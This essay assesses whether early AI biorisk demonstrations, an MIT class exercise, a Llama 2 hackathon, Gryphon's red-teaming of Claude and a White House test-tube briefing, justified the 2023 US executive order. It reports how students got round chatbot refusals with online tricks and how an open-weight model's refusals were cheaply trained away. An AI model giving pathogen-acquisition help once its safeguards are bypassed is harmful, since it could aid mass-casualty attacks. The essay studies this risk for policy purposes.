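# Whether small, uncontrolled AI biorisk exercises should have driven policy in 2023

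## The 2023 decision and the terms needed to judge it

In 2023 the United States government began to treat AI-assisted biological weapons as a matter for national policy. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI), which included new rules on the purchase of synthetic DNA and official studies of how AI might help someone make a weapon. Nobody had yet published a controlled test of whether chatbots give such a person real help, but there had been a handful of demonstrations. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a one-hour class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon with 17 participants.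 The AI company Anthropic had paid for tests of its own chatbot and published little about them, and a biochemist had carried a box of test tubes into a White House briefing. Critics think officials mistook these demonstrations for evidence of a new danger. Defenders answer that if officials wait for a proper trial of a fast-moving technology, the result may come too late to use.

### The terms

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, producing chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes chatbots from biological design tools, which predict or design molecules such as proteins. The 2023 exercises all concerned chatbots, which could contribute to a weapon mostly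 through explanation and planning. Some language models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and modify them, for instance to remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. In 2023 those resources already included search engines, textbooks and the scientific literature, so a chatbot that repeats what a search would have turned up gives little or no uplift, however frightening the answer looks on the page. In symbols:

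uplift = P(success with the model and the web) − P(success with the web alone)

Researchers often report a ratio instead of a difference. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet.

Measuring uplift requires a control group of participants who do the same task without the AI model. An uncontrolled exercise can establish that a chatbot gave correct answers, but it supplies only the probability of success with the model, with no baseline to subtract from it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which 77 novices had chatbots and the web, and another 76 had the web alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together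 model the making of a virus. Four of the 77 completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without chatbots. Without the second group, the four successes would have looked alarming, because people with almost no laboratory training had done difficult work while using a chatbot.

This is a null result, meaning that the study found no statistically significant difference, which does not prove that there is none. In this trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a chatbot that cuts the success rate to about a quarter or one that more than doubles it.

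Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds to what existing tools, such as web search, already allow. It depends on uplift but is not the same quantity. As a rough sketch, suppose that N people would attempt an attack, that each succeeds with probability p₀ using existing tools and p₁ with a chatbot as well, and that a success does harm H. Then:

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

This leaves out anyone who decides to try because of the chatbot. Even so, it shows why people can agree about an experiment and disagree about the danger. If H is millions of deaths, an uplift too small for any affordable trial to detect could still matter a lot. But a large uplift in planning may add almost nothing to p₁ if nearly everyone then fails in the wet lab, where people handle actual biological materials. Past attacks provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Steph Batalis, a researcher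 at CSET, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all, which makes it hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else.

In red-teaming, experts play an adversary to find out what harm a system could help with. Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, to spend more than 150 hours red-teaming Claude, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). Red-teaming shows well what a model will disclose, but it is a poor guide to uplift, because experts know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, and because they have usually not repeated the task with a search engine for comparison. Detailed findings may also be an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone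 cause harm. That can be a good reason to keep them secret, but outsiders then cannot check the conclusion.

Biologists routinely order custom strands of DNA by mail from companies that make them. In DNA synthesis screening, the company checks both what the customer has ordered and who the customer is. As CSET explains, American companies did this voluntarily before the executive order. The US health department had issued guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but nobody could enforce it, and biosecurity specialists had been asking for mandatory rules for nearly two decades. Screening checks the DNA order regardless of where the customer got the idea, so it could be worth having even if chatbots add no risk.

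### Timeline

- April 2023: Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carries the box of test tubes into the briefing, by the dating in Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons*.
- June 2023: Soice and colleagues publish their account of the MIT class exercise.
- July 2023: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns Congress that misuse of AI in biology could cause large-scale destruction, as Semafor later reports.
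- October 2023: Gopal and colleagues publish their account of the hackathon.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- Early 2024: RAND, a policy research organisation, and OpenAI publish controlled studies of planning at a desk.
- 29 April 2024: The White House releases the screening rules that the order called for, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024).
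- January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 5 May 2025: Trump orders agencies to revise or replace the 2024 rules, according to a health department page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
- February 2026: Hong and colleagues publish their laboratory trial.
- June 2026: The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI sign an open letter for mandatory screening, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).
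- September 2026: Anthropic reports that working scientists had got round its biological safeguards, without asserting that they meant harm, as summarised in Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).
- 6 October 2026: Trump and leaders of large AI companies sign a voluntary accord that covers biosecurity, an event described in Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*.
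- 5 November 2026: The White House issues a new national screening policy for recipients of federal life-science funding, the subject of NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*.
- 6 November 2026: Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND publish a reanalysis of the laboratory trial, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*.

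### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about 2023 often slide between these questions:

1. Did the exercises show that chatbots add risk?
2. Did the exercises cause the policy?
3. Was acting right, given what officials knew?

Whether the exercises showed added risk is a question about experimental design, separate from politics. Whether they caused the policy is a historical question, and the answer is less obvious than the dramatic account of the test tubes suggests. According to Bloomberg, the briefing alarmed White House officials and alerted them to the danger. But the campaign for mandatory screening long predated the chatbots being tested, so at least that part of the order had another source. Whether officials were right to act depends on the probabilities, the stakes and the cost of the measures they chose.

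Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A badly designed exercise can prompt a sensible rule. If the exercises had no influence on the order, their missing control groups would be a fair criticism of the researchers but not of the President. A critic who argues that the policy was unjustified because there was no control group needs the further premise that the policy had no other justification. Defenders who argue that the exercises were sound because models have since become dangerous still have to show that the exercises themselves gave some reason to expect this.

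Judging whether someone acted rightly also requires a date, because the answer depends on what they knew at the time. Panjabi, who worked on biosecurity in the Biden White House, recalls receiving an alert in 2023 that a dangerous strain of influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the President at once, and Panjabi advised waiting. His team had agreed beforehand that sustained transmission between people would be the sign of an emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases. His advice would have looked dreadful if a pandemic had started the following week, but it would have been just as reasonable.

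Judging the executive order by what was known in 2023 means asking what a careful official could have believed on 30 October. That official could have known of the class exercise and the briefing, and perhaps of Anthropic's private results. No one had published a comparison with search engines, although a RAND study was under way. Arguably the standard should also include whatever officials could easily have found out. Adding a search-only group to a one-hour class exercise would have required a few more students and one more hour. A wet-lab trial would have taken much longer. The one that Hong and colleagues ran lasted eight weeks, and its results came out more than two years after Biden signed the order.

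Hindsight is a judgment of whether the choice looks sound now, and that judgment has already shifted once within a year. The null result of February 2026 encouraged the doubters. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues reexamined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 chatbots had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might well show more uplift. Both findings matter for whether the government should keep or strengthen its measures today, but they don't affect whether the 2023 decision was reasonable, since nobody had them then.

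### Who holds the main positions

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, is the central figure among the biosecurity researchers who urged action. He conceived the class exercise and co-wrote the hackathon paper. He also packed the test tubes that a colleague took to the White House, according to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. This overlap is a reason for caution in counting the demonstrations as separate pieces of evidence. But the worry extended well beyond his group. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a Senate subcommittee on 8 November 2023 that AI models could "now or in the foreseeable future" help someone create a new pandemic threat, and that work against the risk should begin that day (Inglesby 2023, *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*). Casagrande told Semafor that the models were improving extremely fast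 and already knew more science than he had expected. These researchers cared at least as much about the trend as about what any chatbot could do in 2023.

Some objections came from advocates of open-source AI, who examined the evidence for the biological argument after it appeared in proposals to restrict open-weight models. In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the citations in one such proposal and concluded that, apart from Anthropic's statements about unpublished data, they relied on one experiment "without a control group". Other objections came from laboratory scientists and people who study past weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, told Semafor that a chatbot cannot replace the hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge, that comes from working in a laboratory.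 A chemist who blogs as Chemjobber was blunter, writing in *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024) that officials might as well have looked at a raw steak.

These objections call for different evidence. A search-only control group in a planning exercise would have met 1a3orn's objection but not Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's, because hers concerns what happens after the planning. Her objection is still being debated. In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio replied in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, and that their profession risks relying too heavily on inexperience as a defence. Esvelt listed an affiliation with SecureBio, a non-profit, in both 2023 papers.

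Officials had to choose while all of this was unsettled, and their order combined study with action. CSET welcomed it as a step in the right direction but called the effect of AI on biological risk "still unclear". Their successors revoked the order but still supported checks on synthetic DNA. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a White House official described the Biden-era screening policy as inadequate and technically limited. The replacement that followed in November is stricter, with federal testing of screening systems and penalties for breaking the rules.

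## What the 2023 exercises did and what they could show

The public record of the exercises consists only of two short papers by Esvelt's group, a blog post by Anthropic, and statements to senators by Dario Amodei and Rocco Casagrande. Outsiders can examine the designs of the two MIT exercises, but they have to take much of Anthropic's work on trust because its data never became public.

### An hour in a classroom

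The class exercise took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students and instructors without scientific training split into three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. Each group shared one computer and could question GPT-4 (up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. For an hour, the groups asked these chatbots to take them through identifying, planning and obtaining something that might start a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had learned and how much coaxing the chatbots had needed, and Soice and colleagues wrote their paper from those reports.

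The chatbots named four viruses that specialists also rank among the most threatening, outlined how scientists obtain them, and pointed to published laboratory methods that the researchers thought an expert would also have picked. They missed one technical requirement that makes one of the four even harder to produce.

In their abstract, Soice and colleagues say their results suggest that language models will make pandemic-capable agents "widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory experience. In the methods section, near the end of the paper, they call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". (Researchers who pre-register an experiment write down in advance what they will measure and how.) They did not repeat prompts systematically or keep detailed records, and the only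 replication came from having three groups instead of one. The abstract mentions none of these limitations. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported the main finding to a general audience the same month.

The body of the paper is more cautious than the abstract. It says that chatbots cannot yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour, mainly because too few publicly known viruses could cause one. The researchers thought that one of the four viruses would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but that non-scientists could not make it. They doubted that any of the others would spread widely enough to start one. They conclude that chatbots will help untrained people obtain a pandemic virus if scientists one day publish one that would spread reliably and is not too hard to make. That may well be true, but a one-hour exercise with four viruses that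 did not seem to meet those conditions is only indirect evidence for it.

The best-known weakness of the exercise is that it had no control group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a review of the early studies, identifies it as the only one of four red-teaming studies that made no comparison with internet access. A less discussed problem is that the students could use search engines on their own phones and laptops during the hour. The groups' successes were therefore not due to the chatbots alone, and nobody recorded which discoveries came from the chatbots and which from search. The nine to twelve students also worked together in three groups, so for statistical purposes the sample size is three.

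It is hard to say whether the exercise overstated or understated what a chatbot could do for an untrained person in mid-2023. The students were bright and had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they probably knew better than most people what to ask. But they had only an hour, and a determined person could take months.

### The hackathon

Gopal and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company built a capable model with excellent safeguards and then published its weights, which is a narrower question than critics and admirers tend to suppose. No such model existed, so they simulated one. Even a poorly protected chatbot usually refuses a request from someone who announces a plan to kill people. The researchers reasoned that if participants always announced such a plan, a 2023 model would respond to them much as a future model with near-perfect safeguards would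 respond to everyone.

The researchers used two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, at the time the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's ordinary chat model. Outside developers had retrained the other to answer without regard for ethics or consequences, and the researchers trained it further on virology papers. They recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played an attacker trying to obtain the same virus, which the researchers had chosen because they thought it unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today. Participants put their questions to both models side by side, based their next question on whichever answer was helpful, and searched the web for papers as needed.

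The scoring was better than in the class exercise. Separately from the results, and possibly before seeing them, the researchers used public sources to map several feasible routes to the virus and listed the key information each required. Then they checked the participants' conversations against the list. After one to three hours, nobody had gathered enough for any route, although one person came very close. All but one participant said the modified model was much more helpful than the ordinary one. Both models invented facts and citations, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

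The researchers questioned the modified model themselves about whatever the participants had missed, and found that it could supply every missing item if they asked correctly. They could complete a whole route in under an hour. But they had written the list of answers, so their success shows that the model contained the information and offers little evidence about whether someone who did not already know the answers could have extracted them and recognised them as correct.

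The hackathon did contain a comparison, and it is easy to mistake it for a control. What it compared was roughly this:

effect of removing safeguards = P(success with the modified model and the web) − P(success with the ordinary model and the web)

The second term would have to be the probability of success with the web alone for the result to be uplift. The hackathon compared the two models' answers. It did not measure how removing safeguards affected people's success either, because every participant used both models at once.

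*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) lists six things that an analysis of misuse should cover, and applies the list to seven published studies. It credits Gopal and colleagues with describing the threat clearly, but finds no account of the risk that exists without open models and no evidence of marginal risk. It adds that such a gap does not make a study flawed, but means that the study cannot show, on its own, that open models increase the risk to society. This seems the right verdict on the hackathon, and it matters more because Gopal and colleagues did not confine themselves to safeguards. They concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were, and they proposed that the law hold developers liable for catastrophes that follow.

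### Anthropic's private tests

Gryphon Scientific's red-teaming for Anthropic was a much larger undertaking. Casagrande (2023) described it to a Senate forum in December, in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. His staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions covering knowledge an attacker would need from the beginning of a project to the end. They asked each question at least ten times, because a language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. The models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. One tester, who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus, found that the models could help with common laboratory problems at the level of a postdoctoral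 researcher.

Gryphon also compared the models' performance over time, which neither MIT exercise attempted. Working with the developers, it tested versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that his team had arrived at an unusual moment. He thought that a year earlier they would probably have called the risk low because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and that a year later models that could truly help an attacker might already be on the market.

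Senators heard this detail only after Biden had signed the executive order. In July, the public had Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a blog post that described the method in general terms and withheld the findings as highly sensitive. According to the post, the models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though not often in most areas, and larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

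That is a claim about uplift, and it is hard to see what measurement could have supported it. Later in the same post, Anthropic lists a comparison between language models and a search engine as a very important experiment for future research. 1a3orn, the blogger who checked the evidence behind one proposal to restrict open models, asked in *Propaganda or Science* whether the experts had also spent 150 hours trying to find the same knowledge online. Anthropic does not say in the post. Perhaps the experts knew from long experience what a search would and would not turn up. Their judgment is some evidence, as 1a3orn acknowledged, but nobody outside the project could tell how much.

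Casagrande told the senators that the red-teaming could not by itself show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a language model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He cited the unfinished RAND study as an attempt to find out, and said that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to settle the question.

### A forecast of two to three years

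Amodei had taken Anthropic's findings to the Senate on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), he told senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Current models could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably", which he called the first, nascent signs of risk. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, unless companies put appropriate safeguards in place.

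The extrapolation began with Amodei's proposal to measure an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling roughly every year. Together, these amount to growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 400 times in two years.

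Those numbers are impressive, but they describe what goes into a model. The forecast also assumes that more computing produces more correct answers about biology, and that more correct answers let more people carry out an attack. Gryphon's comparison of old and new versions is decent evidence for the first assumption, but no one had published any evidence for the second. The extrapolation was therefore straightforward, as Amodei called it, only for the model's answers and not for what people could do with them.

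The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, also stated the forecast with fewer hedges when he opened the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he said that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei had written that there was a risk of such dangers in two to three years if safeguards were not in place.

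In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks that models without safeguards are probably now approaching the point where someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology could get through the whole process. If so, his forecast was roughly right, or a little early. But he is judging his own forecast, partly from his company's measurements, and the February 2026 laboratory trial, which also tested mid-2025 models, found no significant difference. Even if the forecast was right, that would not show that it was well supported when he made it.

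### Two missing premises

The case that people built on the exercises was rarely set out in full. It seems to go something like this:

1. With chatbots, people without training quickly obtained accurate information relevant to causing a pandemic.
2. They could not have obtained it about as easily from other sources.
3. Lack of such information is a large part of what stops people from causing a pandemic.
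4. Therefore, chatbots make it substantially easier to cause a pandemic.

The class exercise supports the claim that people got the information, but it doesn't show whether they could have got it elsewhere or whether it was what they lacked. 1a3orn turned these two gaps into requirements for any argument for restricting open models. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that the model provides, or will provide, something people cannot easily get by other means. Stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder is pointless if any encyclopedia explains it. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle. The main difficulty in building an atomic bomb is getting the refined uranium, so governments restrict access to uranium rather than to physics textbooks.

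The blogger 1a3orn informally tested whether web search could have replaced the chatbots, and reported after a handful of Google searches that most of the alarming material in the class exercise was extremely easy to find. This is suggestive, but it has much the same defect as the exercise. 1a3orn was one informed person who already knew what the students had found, so the searches don't show what a group of students starting from nothing would have found with Google.

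1a3orn's argument about obstacles rests on arithmetic that is open to challenge. According to the post, if something else makes up 99.9% of the difficulty, a chatbot can remove only the remaining 0.1%. This treats difficulty as a sum, but an attack is a series of steps that must all succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of getting the information right and a 1% chance of managing the laboratory work, for an overall chance of 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that raises the first figure to 50% increases the overall chance fivefold, to 5 in 1,000, even though the laboratory work is still by far the larger obstacle.

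But that calculation assumes that the two steps are independent, and they probably are not. People who can do the laboratory work also tend to be able to read the scientific literature, so they gain little from a tutor, and those who need the tutor tend to lack the laboratory skills. The more strongly the two abilities are correlated, the less a chatbot adds. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills for the kind of virus they studied, and they suggest that chatbots might open other routes for people outside that group. Whether chatbots do so is an empirical question, and as late as December 2024, Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected access to information through a chatbot with success at any later step.

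1a3orn also complained about how the evidence spread between documents. The blogger followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some led to background material about other systems, and some to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. Two led to what looked like scientific papers, the class exercise and an overview of language models and biological design tools. The overview contained no experiment, cited the class exercise itself, and described the risks as still largely speculative. The exercise also appeared in a report on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety and in a statement from a biosecurity meeting, so all four documents used the same hour of classroom work as evidence.

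The complaint is accurate as a description of that trail but weaker as an account of the whole field, because 1a3orn chose one policy paper to stand for the rest. Commenters also pointed to a footnote in the paper that expressly made no claim that existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but added that the paper discussed the distant future when describing dangers and the present when recommending policy.

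### What the researchers said in reply

One of the hackathon paper's co-authors, writing in a personal capacity, replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The co-author conceded that a search-only group would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one beforehand but decided against it, for reasons the co-author did not give. The co-author also agreed that, without such a group, the paper did not support the assumption that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts.

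The co-author defended the claim about future models, arguing that people use chatbots as cheap domain experts that can explain experimental design or help interpret data, and that this can still be useful when the same material is available in a journal. The co-author asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have almost no effect on pharmaceutical research in the next three to ten years, and said that anyone unwilling to take the bet should explain why weapons research would be different.

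This is a good argument, probably the best that anyone on that side made in 2023, but it does not depend on the hackathon. 1a3orn had already made this point about the paper, and the co-author half agreed, explaining that the team might have made the same claims without the experiment but thought policy audiences would find them less clear. So the hackathon served largely as an illustration, which is fine as long as the audience does not mistake it for a test of the argument.

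1a3orn had a second objection to the argument about ease. If nobody had invented effective web search until 2020, one could replace "LLMs" with "Google search" throughout the paper and get an equally fluent case against search engines, since they also save people from hunting through scattered sources. The parody does not refute the original argument, because search engines may have made biological attacks a little easier and still been worth having. But it does show that greater ease is not enough to justify a restriction. One also has to know how much easier attacks would become and what people would lose under the restriction, and the hackathon did not help answer either question.

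Several people cited information hazards as a reason to withhold evidence. Gopal and colleagues left out the detailed chat logs and offered to consider requests from readers with a legitimate interest. A SecureBio employee argued in the same discussion that to understand biosecurity researchers, one must realise that they have formed their views partly on evidence they dare not publish. The employee admitted that this is difficult, because someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking new laws on the basis of secret evidence must be above reproach in everything it does show, and should pay trusted opponents to examine the rest.

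The hazard is real and justifies withholding transcripts, but it does not explain the missing control group. Reporting that, say, two of eight people with only a search engine completed the checklist would not help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly finds it unlikely that such hazards fully account for how little companies disclose about their testing in general.

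### How far the class result should have moved anyone

1a3orn went further and argued that, the unseen Anthropic data aside, nothing in this body of work could ever have produced the conclusion that open models are fine. That is a little too strong. The chatbots could have failed. They could have refused every question or talked nonsense, and by Casagrande's account the models of a year earlier might have done just that. The class exercise therefore carried some information, and Bayes' rule gives a way of estimating how much. In terms of odds:

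odds after the result = odds before × P(result if chatbots help) ÷ P(result if they do not)

Here "help" means that the chatbots of 2023 gave untrained people substantial uplift. The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that chatbots help. If they do, a class like the one at MIT would have a 95% chance of producing alarming answers. If they do not, the chance would still be 80%, because the chatbots would be repeating public information and the students had search engines too. Suppose also that a well-run controlled trial would find an effect 80% of the time if chatbots help and 5% of the time if they do not.

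| Result | Chance if chatbots help | Chance if they do not | The official's 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class gets alarming answers | 95% | 80% | about 23% |
| Class gets nothing useful | 5% | 20% | about 6% |
| Controlled trial finds an effect | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Controlled trial finds no effect | 20% | 95% | 5% |

For the class, the calculation is (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83, or 23%. For a positive controlled trial, it is 0.16 ÷ 0.20, or 80%. The results differ because the ratio between the middle columns is about 1.2 for the class and 16 for the trial. Around sixteen independent classes, all with alarming results, would be needed to move the official as far as one positive trial. Citing the same class sixteen times adds no new evidence, and two exercises from the same research group are not fully independent.

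Someone might object that 80% is too high. If chatbots that gave no real help would have alarmed the class only half the time, the official should end up at about 32%, which is a noticeable shift but still well short of conviction. An official who already thought it 60% likely that chatbots help would have moved only to 64%, so the class exercise could hardly have been the reason for that belief.

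The calculation gives a different result for the claim that Amodei and the hackathon's co-author cared about most, which was that chatbots would give substantial uplift within a few years. The class is the wrong evidence for that claim, and Gryphon's comparison of versions is better. If an official gave the forecast a 30% chance, and thought rapid improvement between versions was 90% likely if the forecast was right and 50% likely if it was wrong, then seeing that improvement should raise the official's estimate to about 44%. These numbers are as invented as the others, but the result suggests that the most useful finding of 2023 was the rapid improvement between versions, which most of the public never heard about.

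### What needed no control group

Some claims can be tested without a comparison. A single clear failure would refute a company's claim that its safety training keeps dangerous advice from the public, and the class produced several. Soice and colleagues report that the chatbots gave most of their answers freely, with an occasional warning against misuse. Two groups got around the refusals they met by using tricks that were easy to find online, and the third group met no refusals. Students did this within an hour, so the safeguards of mid-2023 were plainly weak, regardless of how useful the information was.

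The hackathon's more lasting finding was that an open-weight model's refusals can be removed at little cost. Within two days of Llama 2's release, people had published versions of a smaller model in the same family with the refusals removed. Gopal and colleagues reported that the retraining that produced the larger uncensored model cost about $200, and estimated that renting the computers to train the original cost roughly $3 million to $6 million. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are public. The evidence was more encouraging for models that stay on a company's own servers, since Anthropic found that fairly simple changes in training, along with output filters, meaningfully reduced harmful answers.

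The tests also showed that capability was rising, which matters for uplift even without a search-only group. The web was improving much more slowly than the models. If people with a model and the web do better every year, while people with the web alone do about as well as before, the gap between them must grow, even if its current size is unknown. But this inference works only for questions that a searcher could not already answer. If a good searcher would have got 90% of Gryphon's questions right, a model that climbed from 30% to 80% might have added very little, however alarming the graph looked. Gryphon already had the several dozen questions, and Casagrande already had people who could mark the answers. Giving the same questions to a few biologists with a search engine would have shown how many a searcher could already answer.

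## How the demonstrations reached officials and what was ordered

Casagrande's findings reached the White House in April 2023, three months before Anthropic published its blog post. After testing AI models for about two months, he brought a box holding a dozen test tubes of synthetic DNA to the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing, in a display he himself called a stunt. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes the DNA as ingredients that might cause the next pandemic if someone assembled them correctly. He told officials that chatbots could help terrorists choose a biological agent and obtain the materials, and that AI would soon help people devise more dangerous agents. Several of the officials later spoke to Bloomberg, and they had been most startled that a chatbot had helped decide what went into the tubes.

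### Two accounts of the box

The chatbot was Claude, according to the Bloomberg article, which Chemjobber quotes in part. Anthropic let Casagrande brief the government freely on his team's findings. To make the findings vivid, he asked Esvelt to buy the DNA needed for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested, and Claude gave tips on the purchase. Casagrande then assembled the box.

*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The New York Times, April 2026) gave a different account. In this version, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen and received accurate instructions, including which raw materials to buy. He filled the tubes and packed the box himself, and an unnamed colleague took it to the meeting.

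In both accounts, Esvelt helped prepare the materials, someone else carried them in, and the pieces were unassembled. The accounts differ on which chatbot was involved and who packed the box. Perhaps Casagrande's team questioned Claude while Esvelt separately questioned ChatGPT, which would explain the first difference but not the second. Bloomberg's sources in the room could vouch for what they saw and heard, but they had not watched anyone prepare the box. Esvelt would know what he packed, but the newspaper published its version three years later.

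The discrepancy affects how far the box can be trusted as evidence, because the conversation behind it is not public, though it hardly changes how dangerous chatbots are. Outsiders cannot check how many attempts it took, what the chatbot got wrong, or how much the person asking already knew. In both versions, that person was an expert.

### What the tubes showed

The box showed that someone could buy the materials. This was useful for officials who might have assumed that the law prevented it, because screening was voluntary at the time. But the buyer in Bloomberg's account was an MIT professor, the kind of customer a careful DNA company has good reason to trust. Unless he concealed his identity, his purchase is poor evidence that a stranger with no laboratory could have bought the same materials.

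The demonstration did not show that anyone needed the chatbot. That would have required a second shopping list for comparison, made by someone with only a search engine. Bloomberg's podcast host asked the reporter, Riley Griffin, what a bioterrorist could do with a chatbot that he couldn't do with a search engine. She answered that researchers had been struck by how good the chatbots were at brainstorming. Anthropic had reported a similar impression in July, and it may well be right, but the tubes were not evidence for it.

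The box also did not show that a novice could turn its contents into a virus. Bloomberg acknowledged that the materials were not infectious without technical laboratory work. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared the task to taking apart a Swiss watch and rebuilding it, and told The New York Times he doubted that a do-it-yourself enthusiast could manage it. Still, which DNA someone orders matters a great deal, because people can reconstruct some viruses entirely from their genetic sequence, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. Chemjobber's complaint that a raw steak would have served just as well therefore goes too far.

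The display was therefore better evidence about the DNA market than about chatbots. Officials could reasonably conclude from it that DNA orders needed stricter checks, but it could not show that Claude or ChatGPT had made an attack much easier, because it included no comparison with people working without a chatbot.

### Whether the box moved the policy

The case that the briefing influenced policy rests mainly on Griffin's reporting. She first heard of it from government officials who had watched it, and she concluded that these early briefings began a "massive undertaking by government" to think about biological risk in a new way. Testimony from people in the room is better evidence than the fact that Biden signed an order six months later. But her sources are anonymous, and even if the briefing alarmed officials in April, they could have drafted the same provisions in October without seeing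 the box.

The officials who have spoken under their own names tend to give other reasons. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, is probably the most important witness because he led the work on the order. According to the profile *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*, a meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues hardened his views. They warned him about software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech and chatbots that would soon exploit holes in computer code. Reed agreed that the White House worried about homemade bioweapons, but added that "we're just as worried about what scammers can do".

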